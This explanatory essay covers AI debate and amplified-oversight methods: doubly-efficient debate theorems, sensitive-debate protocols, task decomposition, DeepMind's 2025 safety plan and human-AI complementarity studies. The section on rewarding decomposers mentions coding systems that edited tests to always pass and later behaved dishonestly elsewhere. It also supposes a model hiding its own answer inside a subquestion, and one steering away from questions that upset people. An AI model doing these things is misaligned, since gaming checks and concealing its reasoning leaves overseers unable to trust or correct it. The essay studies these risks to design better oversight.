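In complexity theory, an oracle answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a formal system in which machines do the computation and human judgment is an oracle. Two AI debaters, A and B, argue about an answer, and a verifier consults the oracle only a limited number of times.

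In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She plans to find the relevant studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. A machine can do most of this, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgment.

A carries out the plan. Whenever it reaches a question that calls for judgment, it states the probability that a person would say yes. For example, it might state a probability of 3/4 that a person would call a study clearly flawed. A and B then generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it to decide whether to treat the study as flawed. B can stop the debate at any step and challenge A's probability. If B does, human raters answer that one question, and A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to A's probability. If B never objects, A's final answer stands.

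The main theorem depends on how much small changes in human judgment can affect the final answer. Suppose a different group of people, O′, replaces the original group, O. The plan is K-Lipschitz if, for every question the plan might have to answer,

|P(final answer is yes with O) − P(final answer is yes with O′)| < K × D,

where D is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities of saying yes to any single query. If K is 2 and the groups never differ by more than one percentage point, the probability of a final yes changes by less than two points.

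Now suppose that a K-Lipschitz plan takes T steps and gives the right answer more than two-thirds of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is a debate with these properties:

- The number of human judgments is at most proportional to K².
- The honest debater's work is at most proportional to K²T log T.
- The honest debater wins at least 3/5 of the time, even if the other has unlimited computing power.

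The debaters must also be able to question separate copies of each other that haven't seen the rest of the debate. Repeating the whole debate and taking the majority result makes the honest side more likely to win.

The limit on human judgments doesn't include T, so if K stays the same, a plan with a million steps needs no more judgments than a plan with a thousand. But K can be roughly as large as T, and then asking people about every step would take fewer judgments. The method saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written would sample a disputed judgment about 20 million times, presumably because the constants were chosen to keep the proof simple.

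A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), shows that a verifier can judge a debate about a computation with about a million logical operations by reading 23 bits. The verifier reads 20 bits to find out which operation one debater disputes, and 3 more to check it. This result assumes all-powerful debaters and a precisely defined problem, so we can't infer from it how long a person would need to judge a study about caffeine.

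### What the oracle leaves out

The 2023 proof doesn't require the oracle to be human. If aliens answered the questions, the honest debater would still win, but the debate would establish what follows from the aliens' judgments. This matches the claim that the human is needed to define a good answer. The theorem allows machines to do all the breaking up of problems, as long as the final answer depends on the judgments of the right people.

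It gives much less support to the idea of a decomposer that knows nothing about people, because the debaters also have access to the oracle, which represents their ability to predict what a person would say. Debater A has to state accurate probabilities, and debater B has to know when they are wrong. Garrabrant wanted to keep this kind of knowledge out of the machines. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their model may assume AI systems have too much of it, and ask whether approximate knowledge would be enough.

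The theorem also applies only to work that people could have checked themselves, given enough time to read every step. It allows for random variation in human judgments, but it doesn't settle what happens if people are reliably wrong about some questions.

Someone also has to supply the plan. In another version, A writes and justifies the plan, and B can challenge any step of the justification. This would help with the laundry room only if A claimed to have considered everything people use the room for. B could then dispute that claim, but the person judging it would need to know what the room is used for on Thursdays.

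### Sending a breakdown back

A user may not be able to check every subquestion, but she can refuse breakdowns that would be too hard to check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of refusal into a debate. Like prover-estimator debate, its protocol is for arguments that can survive a few mistakes. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim to examine further.

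Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one at random. If she says only 50 do, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him reject this breakdown without finding an error.

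If Alice splits a claim into 99 smaller ones, three times in a row, and Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one each time, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64. Running the debate about 300 times raises that probability to 99%. Checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take 99³ checks, or almost a million.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol for these problems can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Any large improvement would have to use some regularity in how people judge, so decomposers that know something about people may have an advantage.

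Their rule doesn't catch missing questions. The protocol assumes that combining correct subanswers gives the correct answer. A breakdown with questions only about loads and costs violates this assumption, and somebody has to notice. The association could give the same problem to a second decomposer, preferably of a different kind, and look at the questions that only one of them asked.

It should also limit how many times a decomposer can resubmit a breakdown. Suppose the association mistakenly accepts 5% of bad breakdowns. If the decomposer submits 20 bad ones, the chance that the association accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A well-intentioned decomposer could cause this problem by revising its work until people stop objecting. After a few rejections, it would be better for a person to split the question.

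### Rewarding a decomposer for its results

A model rewarded for its results may learn better ways to split a problem than people would use, but people may find those splits harder to check. For example, to forecast how many passengers will take the number 9 bus on Monday, a person would probably ask about last Monday's passengers and the weather. The model might learn to add a question about how many coffees the kiosk by the stop sold on Friday, because this improves its forecasts. A transport planner can check the forecast by counting passengers, but she may not know why the question helps, or whether it will still help if the kiosk changes its prices.

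*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, calls for oversight that can take an AI system's reasons into account even if nobody can put them into words, but it doesn't offer a method for such oversight.

The model might also learn to solve the problem itself and hide the solution in a subquestion, such as "Is 340 a reasonable number of passengers for a Monday?" If 340 is right, this earns the same reward as a real breakdown, but people can't see where the number came from. Developers could test for this by changing the subanswers and checking whether the final answer changes, much as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did by adding mistakes.

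If developers used residents' satisfaction in a survey as a proxy for a good decision about the laundry room, the decomposer might learn to avoid questions whose answers upset people. Li and colleagues point out that AI systems trained to write software have sometimes learned to cheat by editing the tests to always pass. Some of these systems then behaved dishonestly in tasks unrelated to software. A badly chosen reward could therefore change a decomposer's intentions as well as how it breaks up problems.

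As a compromise, the model could propose ten breakdowns, people could discard any they couldn't follow, and developers could reward whichever remaining one gave the best result. People would sometimes discard the most accurate breakdown. The planner might reasonably keep the question about coffee, because she will soon find out if the forecasts get worse, but the association shouldn't accept a breakdown it can't follow, because it may never find out that the recommendation was bad.

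### Amplified oversight in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind uses the term "amplified oversight" for methods in which AI helps people judge the work of AI systems more capable than those people. These methods aim to make a person's feedback as good as if she understood all of the system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. The company's 2025 plan includes both iterated amplification and debate among these methods.

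The plan gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long, which would take even expert lawyers a very long time to check. A second AI system finds a possible flaw in a few lines, and a person decides whether it is a flaw, given what the people who asked for the contract wanted. The system selects which part of the problem the person sees, and the person supplies the standard for judging it. If the system misses a flaw, the person will probably never see the lines that contain it.

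*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* doesn't say that a human must always do the decomposing. In its account of iterated amplification, the burden of combining the answers falls "initially on the human". As people come to trust AI, they could let it imitate or take over some of their judgments. They would generally stay involved in training, evaluation and monitoring to make sure the system respects their values, but the paper describes the form of their involvement as "an open question".

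Researchers have had mixed results in deciding when to use a person's answer and when to use a model's. Jain and colleagues found that choosing according to the AI's confidence worked better for checking facts than relying on either alone. Shi and colleagues had less success on a wider range of tasks. Always choosing correctly between the unassisted raters and Anthropic's Sonnet model would have got 78.0% of the questions right, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, even the best rule for choosing was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the more accurate of the two.

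Shi and colleagues also compared pairing a model with people and pairing it with another model. On questions set aside for testing, always picking the better of a person's answer and a model's would have been right 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 75% for always picking the better of Sonnet's and Gemini's. They chose tasks on which models made many mistakes, so people may have less to add on other tasks. On these tasks, though, a developer who replaced the human informants with a second model would have lost some corrections that only people could make.
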